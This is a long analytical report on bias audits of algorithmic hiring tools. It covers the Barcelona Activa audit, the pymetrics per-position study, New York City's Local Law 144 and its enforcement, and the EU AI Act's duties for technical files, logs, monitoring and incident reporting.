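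Nobody aged 55 or over appears at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Their complete absence over five years looks more like the result of a cut-off at registration or in the data export than of thousands of separate choices by analysts. The audit mentions a data cut-off as one possibility. A note on how the agency had prepared the data would have shown why they were missing.

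The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points even if analysts treated women no better, so falling rates can explain more than half of the narrowing but not all of it. The 2017 figure covers only the last four months of the year.

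Some of the audit's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that 24% of entries lack the candidate's gender, which leaves about 378,000, but it also counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women. It reports 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them, which is less than one person. The main gaps between women and men probably hold despite errors like these, but missing data could still distort them, for example if shortlisted women left the gender question blank more often than other women did.

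### How equal totals can hide a gap

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through an agency, and that part-time jobs are easier to get than full-time ones.

| | Men who applied | Men shortlisted | Women who applied | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 800 | 80 (10%) | 400 | 30 (7.5%) | 0.75 |
| Part-time | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 90 (15%) | 0.75 |
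| All jobs | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1.00 |

Women are less likely than men to get either kind of job. The totals match only because more women apply for the kind that is easier to get. Totals can also match when an agency favours men for some jobs and women for others.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case at pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play online games and uses the results to recommend some of them to employers. The study analysed about 4 million applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had published totals of this kind and seen no cause for concern.

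Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. In 10.6% of the positions they tested, Black applicants' impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to these positions. Most applicants did not state their race, so the researchers believe the true extent is greater than these figures show.

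The overall figures in Barcelona were less misleading than the audit suggests. The reassuring figures compare registration with hiring, while the gaps are in shortlisting, an earlier step. Overall shortlisting rates differed by 6.5 percentage points in 2017, so anyone who compared them would have seen the problem without breaking the data down by salary or hours.

### Four years after the last entry

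About 540 entries for each sex would have been enough to detect a gap of that size, by the formula used earlier for the employer's screening tool. The agency averaged some 8,300 entries a month over the five years. Even if it handled only a tenth of that at the start, and allowing for people who appear more than once, it could have found the gap within months.

The findings appeared nearly nine years after the first entry and almost four years after the last. FINDHR, the EU research project that paid for the audit, began its first reporting period in November 2022, after the data ended, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The data that revealed the gap had been there all along, so the delay came from nobody having the job of looking for it.

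FINDHR's funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not measure privacy risks or weaknesses in governance, though missing records are partly a governance problem. WIDE+ (2025), a women's rights group in the same project, notes that Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas.ai, the firm whose audit method she used. She recommends that agencies monitor hiring continuously, with support from independent evaluators. Her firm could sell that service, which is a reason to look for other evidence that it works.

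### Causes the missing records put out of reach

The outcome data are good evidence of where women fell behind, but not of why. Galdón-Clavell writes that the gaps could come from the mix of people who registered, TalentClue's filtering, or the analysts' choices, but she could not separate their effects.

Suppose an analyst who needs an office administrator types *administrativo*, the masculine form of the Spanish word, and many women have described themselves as *administrativa*. TalentClue will miss those women if it looks only for exact matches, but neither the agency nor the auditor knew whether it also recognises related words. With a record of the keyword and the results, an auditor could have repeated the search using both forms and counted the women who appeared.

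The remedy depends on the answer. A list of standard search terms would fix the keyword problem but would not stop an analyst from passing over women whose profiles they see. If the men had more relevant experience, the agency might not be discriminating. Candidates' own preferences could also explain the full-time gap, since an analyst may pass over people who have asked for shorter hours. The audit wrongly rules this out on the grounds that analysts decide whom to match to each vacancy.

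Better logs can at least show the step where a gap arises. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, logs which profiles its recruiters view, click on and contact. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) used these logs to study recruitment for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, counting everyone whose CV was online.

When recruiters searched without automatic recommendations, the ratio was 0.69 for the profiles they viewed and 0.81 for the people they contacted. The imbalance was therefore already present in the profiles that came up, and the recruiters' later choices reduced it. Contacting only the top automatic recommendations would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates reached 0.85.

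The logs do not contain the recruiters' reasons, and recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. Kaya works for Jobindex. The researchers had to guess many candidates' gender from their first names. They compared the selected candidates with everyone in the database, not only with people qualified for the job, so some of the imbalance may reflect which vacancies employers advertised.

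Pymetrics had kept enough records to rerun its decisions, whereas Barcelona Activa cannot repeat any of its past searches. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, Pymetrics ran the stored game results of 939 applicants through 495 of its models to see how each person would have fared in jobs they never applied for. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

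### What vendors tell public buyers

TalentClue's vendor did not give Barcelona Activa or the auditor its matching method or the results of any fairness tests. The agency had the outcomes and the vendor knew how the search worked, so neither could have explained the gaps alone. One remedy is for public bodies to question vendors before buying.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how vendors fill in the AI FactSheet, a form from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and oversight. The researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, and interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public bodies.

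Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". At least 21 forms had no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test.

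The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors treated the form partly as advertising, because the coalition puts completed forms in a searchable catalogue. They worried that competitors would obtain technical details through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that model was trained on. Some buyers had little interest in such details, and the coalition mainly checked whether the forms were complete.

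The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. The sample is small, and the researchers worked as volunteers within the coalition. But the pattern fits the Barcelona case, where the agency would probably have learned from a form like this what TalentClue was for and little about how it ranked people.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation and to judge quality through pilots, tests and independent audits. Buyers can also put their demands in the contract. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, recommends that employers require selection rates for each position and demographic group. Galdón-Clavell wants public agencies to secure documents, evaluation results and operational data before they use a system. A contract will probably get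 more information from a vendor than a voluntary form, since the buyer has the most leverage before signing.

### Auditing the whole system

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the software alone, which is all that some laws require, would have passed the Barcelona service as fair. Her evidence does not quite support this, because the near-equal totals cover everything from registration to hiring and so include the choices of analysts and employers. Nobody tested TalentClue by itself. Her audit does show that someone with outcome data from the whole process can find gaps without the vendor's help. To find the cause, an auditor would also have to test each part of the process separately.

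Aviation has long audited how parts work together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed, without adequate review, how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft. Pilots had not been trained to handle the resulting errors. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) begin with these crashes and ask whether AI has comparable audits. They searched six databases in November 2024, added papers from their own collection, and narrowed 4,259 documents to 58.

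Some of the audits in those documents check the connections inside one system, such as whether patient records reach a model in the right format. Others look at how a system fits the people who use it, such as the analysts who read TalentClue's results. A third group covers AI systems that feed other AI systems, such as a language model that summarises patients' records for a model that predicts their risk.

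AI auditing is still at an early stage. About two-thirds of the documents reviewed proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and only about a quarter discussed involving vendors. Aviation, by contrast, requires independent auditors, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. Some AI audits were described as covering a system but measured only its model. The review covered mostly academic publications in English, so it may have missed audits that companies did not publish.

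Only four of the 58 documents assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has and uses clear authority over the decisions made with a system. At Barcelona Activa, one analyst handled each vacancy from the first keyword to the shortlist, and nobody had a way to review the analyst's choices.

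## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Barcelona Activa's gaps stayed hidden partly because nobody had the job of looking for them. In New York City, by contrast, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias by race and sex within the past year. The city has enforced this rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously made bias audits of commercial software compulsory.

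### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

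According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also does not cover software that searches for people who have not applied for a specific job. It therefore probably would not cover the searches that analysts ran in Barcelona.

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the number of people, selection rate and impact ratio for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

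Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, and must tell them which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

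### One calculation by race and sex

DCWP's rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants of known race and sex. These are five of its 14 combined groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
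| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate of all 14 groups, so the auditor divides every other rate by theirs. For Black men, the result is 95/226 divided by 215/412, or 0.806. The ratio for women as a whole is 0.979 and for Black applicants as a whole is 0.84, so a reader can't tell from either figure how close Black men are to the 0.8 mark.

Native American women are the only group in the example with a ratio below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. They also make up less than 1% of the applicants, and the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group below 2%. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

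For tools that give scores, auditors instead calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, though the median may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 130 men and 70 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

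### What the law leaves out

The law sets no pass mark, and an employer may keep using a tool after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit need not cover age, disability, or validity (whether the tool's scores predict who will do the job well). A tool that picked applicants at random would have good impact ratios but would not help the employer find good workers.

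The law also does not require development records, whereas the EU's AI Act requires technical files. An auditor can complete the required calculations from a table of results without learning what the model predicts, whose data trained it or which alternatives the vendor rejected. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice auditors may have limited choice, because most employers rent their tools. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data.

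### Why silence proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The employers were mostly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

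These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because a recruiter's opinion carries more weight than the tool's score. If two employers rent the same software but describe their hiring processes differently, the law might cover only one of them.

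Outsiders cannot check those descriptions. If the law covered 30 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that 60% had complied. If it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a researcher can count employers that comply but not employers that fail to. (Galdón-Clavell later cited the study as showing that 5% of covered employers had posted audits, which nobody can know.)

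Employers do use this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, one lawyer said that several clients had put aside their audits after the final rules narrowed the definition. Other employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

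Employers may also have a reason to hide an audit they have already paid for. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a case, and losing a lawsuit may cost much more than the city's fines. Several audit firms told researchers that clients with covered tools had bought audits and then declined to post them. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

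### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, but they counted ratios, not audits, and each audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 ratios in an audit had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 38% of audits would contain at least one. This difference in counting explains much of the gap, and the later and larger sample may explain the rest.

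The data behind the ratios were often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. DCWP's example, which leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex, shows how much missing data can affect a ratio. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, based on 170 selected out of 390. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all, or rise to 1.27 if it had selected them all.

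Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

An employer with too little data of its own may use "test data", for which DCWP has set no standards. About 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does.

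The reports also contained little information about the tools. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for, and in 86% they could not tell when the employer had first used it, although the law requires that date. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Without a version number, nobody could tell whether a change in the ratios between years came from a new model or from new applicants.

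### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they could not show what other employers were doing.

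DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits. DCWP also asks complainants to name the tool and its type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never gave notice.

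The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those refusals matter more than the improvements, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool has treated their group badly.

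A new commissioner took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) mentions AI-driven discrimination among the issues the department now faces, but the early initiatives it describes concern consumer fees and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which became law the same month without the mayor's signature, requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't amend Local Law 144.

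### Fair on average, unfair for particular jobs

Even a complete and honest audit can miss discrimination if it combines data from different jobs. DCWP lets an auditor pool data from several employers, even if those employers used the tool to hire for different types of positions.

In their study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford and two other universities, found this problem for Asian as well as Black applicants. Asian applicants' pooled impact ratio was 0.91, which would not have caused concern, but they faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, about half the share for Black applicants. Those positions received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. By the same test, white applicants faced adverse impact in 0.5% of positions.

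If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The software put Black applicants at a disadvantage in 16.7% of computing positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the effect in HCAMag with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job, and the model recommends half of the white applicants for each. If it recommends 60% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 35% for finance jobs, their overall rate is 47.5% and the pooled ratio is 0.95. The ratio for finance alone is 0.70.

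Positions differed because pymetrics trained a separate model for each one. Each model used results from online games to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. A pooled audit therefore averages the results of hundreds of models, even though applicants for a position are assessed only by the model for that position.

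Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use, and an earlier study it funded found a constraint for this purpose in seven models. Gaps still appeared, possibly because later applicants differed from the people in the training data.

Impact ratios also cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every job they apply for. Among people who applied for ten positions, the pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten, more than the researchers would expect if each decision were independent. They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent made-up CVs to 108 large US companies, in which rejections did look independent. But those CVs were designed to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so differences in ability rather than a shared vendor may explain some of the contrast.

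The study shows that the pooling DCWP allows could hide discrimination. It does not show that a tool passed one of the city's audits and then discriminated, because the applications date from 2018 to 2022, before the city began enforcing Local Law 144. The researchers also did not know how well the models predicted job performance or what employers did with the recommendations. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. One question under US law is whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer it because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and records of the alternatives the company considered would have helped.

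They recommend that auditors test each position separately. This is right for large employers, but small ones would often get no clear answer. Positions in the study received about 2,400 applications on average, only about 90 of them from people who had identified themselves as Black, and many positions had too few to test at all. For small employers, an auditor could report pooled figures alongside results for every position with enough applications to test.

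### The case for the law

Before 2023, job applicants had almost no way to see how a commercial hiring tool treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits only because the law required employers to publish them, and have turned the figures into a public dataset. The Comptroller also used published audits to show that DCWP had missed likely violations.

The requirement to combine race and sex has also proved useful. Every ratio below 0.8 that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, so comparing only women and men would have revealed none of them.

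Supporters can add that auditing is a new trade and that most of its faults have practical remedies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), describe software they built to automate the required tests and offer their experience to other cities and states drafting similar laws. They work for an audit firm that would gain from such laws. Gerchick and colleagues, who do not sell audits, propose a public archive of all audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a version number for each tool.

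This defence is convincing about the audits that exist, but it does little for applicants to employers that publish nothing. Better formats would not help them either. To help them, the city would have to narrow employers' discretion, for instance by requiring everyone who uses automated screening to register the tool and explain any claim that the law does not cover it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

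The employer chooses the auditor, or the vendor does so for its customers. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. DCWP's ban on financial interests still lets an auditor take a fee from the company it audits, and its ban on working for the employer or vendor applies only during the audit, so an auditor could accept a job with the client the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods that would prevent this.

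Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One audit firm, unnamed in their discussion, declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The firm may be lenient, but its clients may also have chosen not to publish audits that their tools failed.

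There is no direct evidence that New York's auditors have changed results to please clients, but Wright and colleagues point to research on air pollution, where regulated companies and their outside auditors have reported false data. The auditor's dependence on the client may do harm even if the auditor does every calculation honestly, because the rules let the two decide together which period to examine, which employers' data to pool, and whether the firm's own data are sufficient.

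Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing their research, though the researchers had to keep some company information confidential. They fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and want legislators to consider making access for researchers compulsory.

New York could also weaken the client's influence without paying for the audits itself. If auditors had to send every completed report to DCWP as well as to the client, an employer could no longer hide an unfavorable one. If the city assigned auditors from a pool, an auditor would not lose business by being strict.

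California is also moving towards independent oversight of AI in the workplace. Two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, are central to the effort, as Belsky reported in *California creates independent AI auditors* (2026). Questions remain about who will oversee the auditors. New York's experience suggests that officially recognizing auditors would achieve little if companies could still choose the most lenient one and keep its report private.

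## Documentation and logging under the EU AI Act

New York makes employers publish audit results but requires no record of how a vendor developed its hiring tool. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead requires vendors to document a system's design and testing in detail. Officials may inspect these documents, but the public will see little of them.

The Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties do not begin until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the Act helps anyone detect harm sooner.

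A vendor might launch software for scoring CVs in January 2028, a delivery company might start using it in April, and a rejected applicant might complain in November. The Act would require these records along the way.

| Step | Record | Who makes it | When, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Technical file, including a plan for monitoring | Vendor | Before launch, kept for ten years after it |
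| Approval | Signed declaration that the tool complies | Vendor | Before launch, kept for ten years after it |
| Registration | Entry in a public EU database | Vendor | Before launch |
| Daily use | Automatic logs | The software | Kept for at least six months |
| Serious incident | Report to a national authority | Vendor | Usually within 15 days of learning of it |

The Act calls the vendor a "provider". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds its own hiring tool is therefore both provider and deployer.

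Some scoring systems may fall outside the Act, because it covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. Banks have scored borrowers with logistic regression for decades. Hand-written rules like those of the Dutch student finance agency might also fall outside the Act.

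### The technical file

Article 11 of the Act requires the vendor to write the technical file before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include most of the development records an auditor would want. The vendor must describe the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. It must also supply datasheets that explain where the training data came from and how staff selected and labelled it. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible, and cover potentially discriminatory effects.

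If the vendor trained its tool to predict which applicants recruiters invited to interview in the past, it would have to state this in the file, and a competent reader could see that the tool may repeat the recruiters' preferences. Article 10 also requires vendors to state their assumptions about what their data measure. The developers of the US care-programme algorithm would have had to state that they were using cost to measure need.

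The Act doesn't say how large a gap in performance between groups is acceptable. The vendor chooses its own performance measures and explains in the file why they are suitable, so a weak test can meet the documentation requirement. Small and medium-sized vendors may use a simplified version of the file.

Ten years can be too short a time to keep documents. In 2023, investigators of the Dutch student grants wanted papers from 2012.

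### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The vendor may need personal data about applicants to test for discrimination. EU data protection law most strictly limits the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex is not one of them, so the vendor can compare men and women under the ordinary rules.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The article already applies, so vendors can run these bias tests before the high-risk duties begin.

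A company that uses sensitive personal data to correct bias in an AI system must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict who can see the sensitive data, use pseudonyms or similar protections, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them access it, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

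These safeguards protect applicants but could hinder a later audit. An outside auditor may be unable to see the data behind a vendor's claim that it found no ethnic bias, and after the deletion nobody can repeat the test. Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity. Only providers of high-risk systems must look for bias. The delivery company may test the tool on its own applicants, but this article doesn't require it to.

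### The vendor approves its own tool

Once the file is complete, the vendor itself decides whether the tool complies, under the "internal control" procedure in Article 43. The vendor checks its quality management, examines the file, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration and can start selling the tool. Of the stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor.

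The drafters of the Act defended this as a starting point, because professional certifiers were used to checking product safety and had little experience with risks such as discrimination. The national arrangements for outside assessment later ran late, which gives the drafters some support. The vendor's engineers also know the tool best and can correct a fault before anyone has used it. A vendor that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, far more than New York's penalties.

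One objection is that the company deciding whether the tool is ready also profits from the launch. Even in good faith, it may overlook a harm its engineers never considered, and nobody outside the company has to read the file unless an authority asks for it. If the law produces more documents but nobody new reads them, evidence could go unexamined for years, as it did in Rotterdam and the US hospitals.

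Compulsory outside assessment would ensure that someone other than the vendor reads the documentation, but the vendor would probably pay the assessor, which creates the conflict of interest seen in New York. Random inspections by public authorities would avoid that conflict. Authorities can already inspect, but the Act sets no minimum number of inspections. If self-assessment works badly, the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and credit systems without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object.

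### What the logs contain

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official text, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must cover events that help to identify risks and major changes, and events that help the vendor and the deployer to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

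No such list exists for hiring or credit, so the CV tool's vendor must decide for itself whether to log each applicant's score, the version of the model and the recruiter's final decision. Article 12 does not expressly require the vendor to link the log to applicants' sex.

The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months of logs is too little for many employers to detect discrimination. To detect the gap in the earlier screening example, an employer needed about 900 applicants of each sex. An employer that deletes its logs after 26 weeks would need 35 women to apply every week to have that many on file at once. With ten a week, it would have at most 260 on file and about a one-in-three chance of detecting the gap. Keeping monthly totals for each sex after deleting the individual entries would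 avoid this problem, but the Act doesn't require it.

Privacy law gives firms a reason to keep shorter logs. Flux Point Studios, a software company, advises firms to log only what the Act's purposes require and to replace names with pseudonyms where they can.

Software also cannot log what happens away from the screen. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the deployer's duties, requires the delivery company to put competent people with real authority in charge of overseeing the tool. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many firms will offer an organisation chart as proof. The IAPP would rather see a named reviewer, the events that should make that person intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

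Banks follow somewhat different rules. They keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires, and the Act treats them as having met their monitoring duty if they comply with that law's rules on internal governance. Before using a credit model, they must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the authority of the result, which a private employer like the delivery company generally doesn't have to do.

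### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, an unofficial copy). Nobody had this job at Barcelona's employment agency. Of the Act's duties, this one probably has the best chance of shortening the time to detection, because it does not depend on a complaint.

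Its value will depend on details the Act leaves open, such as how often the vendor must compare groups. The delivery company holds much of the evidence, such as whom it hired and how they performed, but the Act requires it to inform the vendor only "where relevant". The Commission was originally going to prescribe a standard monitoring plan, but now it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. This lets each vendor adapt its plan to its product, but authorities will find the plans harder to compare.

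The delivery company must also monitor the tool, following the vendor's instructions. If the company has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. This duty is stronger than any in the New York law, but it begins only when somebody notices the danger.

### Reporting a serious incident

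Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring counts.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a vendor to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so, and at most 15 days after the vendor or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means harm to people's collective interests in several EU countries. A vendor whose tool discriminates in many countries at once might have only two days. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

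Suppose the vendor's analyst confirms on 2 October that the CV tool discriminates unlawfully against women at the delivery company. Under the 15-day rule, the vendor must report this to the authority by 17 October. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Until it tells the authority, the vendor may not change the tool in any way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This should preserve the faulty version for investigators who want to search through old versions.

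But the tool has been in use since April, and the first six months of harm came before any deadline applied. A company that never compares women and men may never become aware of an incident. A company that does find a gap may dispute that it's an incident, since indirect discrimination is lawful if the employer can justify it. After finding a gap, the company could take much longer than 15 days to decide that it breaks the law.

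The reports may help people beyond the first employer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority that received similar reports from three employers could investigate the vendor before a fourth noticed a problem. The Commission published the draft for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), after the Act's 2 August deadline for the guidance.

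### Who may read the records

The rejected applicant has few rights to see any of this. The delivery company must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. If the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harmed her rights, Article 86 entitles her to have the company clearly explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must consider her complaint in its work but does not have to rule on her case.

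Even a good explanation will not show a rejected applicant how the tool treated other women. If she was rejected in April and complains in November, the company may already have deleted the log of her application.

| Reader | Technical file | Training data | Source code | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those it controls |
| Employer | No, only the instructions for use | No | No | Those it controls |
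| Market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes | As a last resort | On request, with reasons |
| Equality body | Through the authority | No express right | No express right | Probably, through the authority |
| Applicant | No | No | No | Her own personal data, under data protection law |
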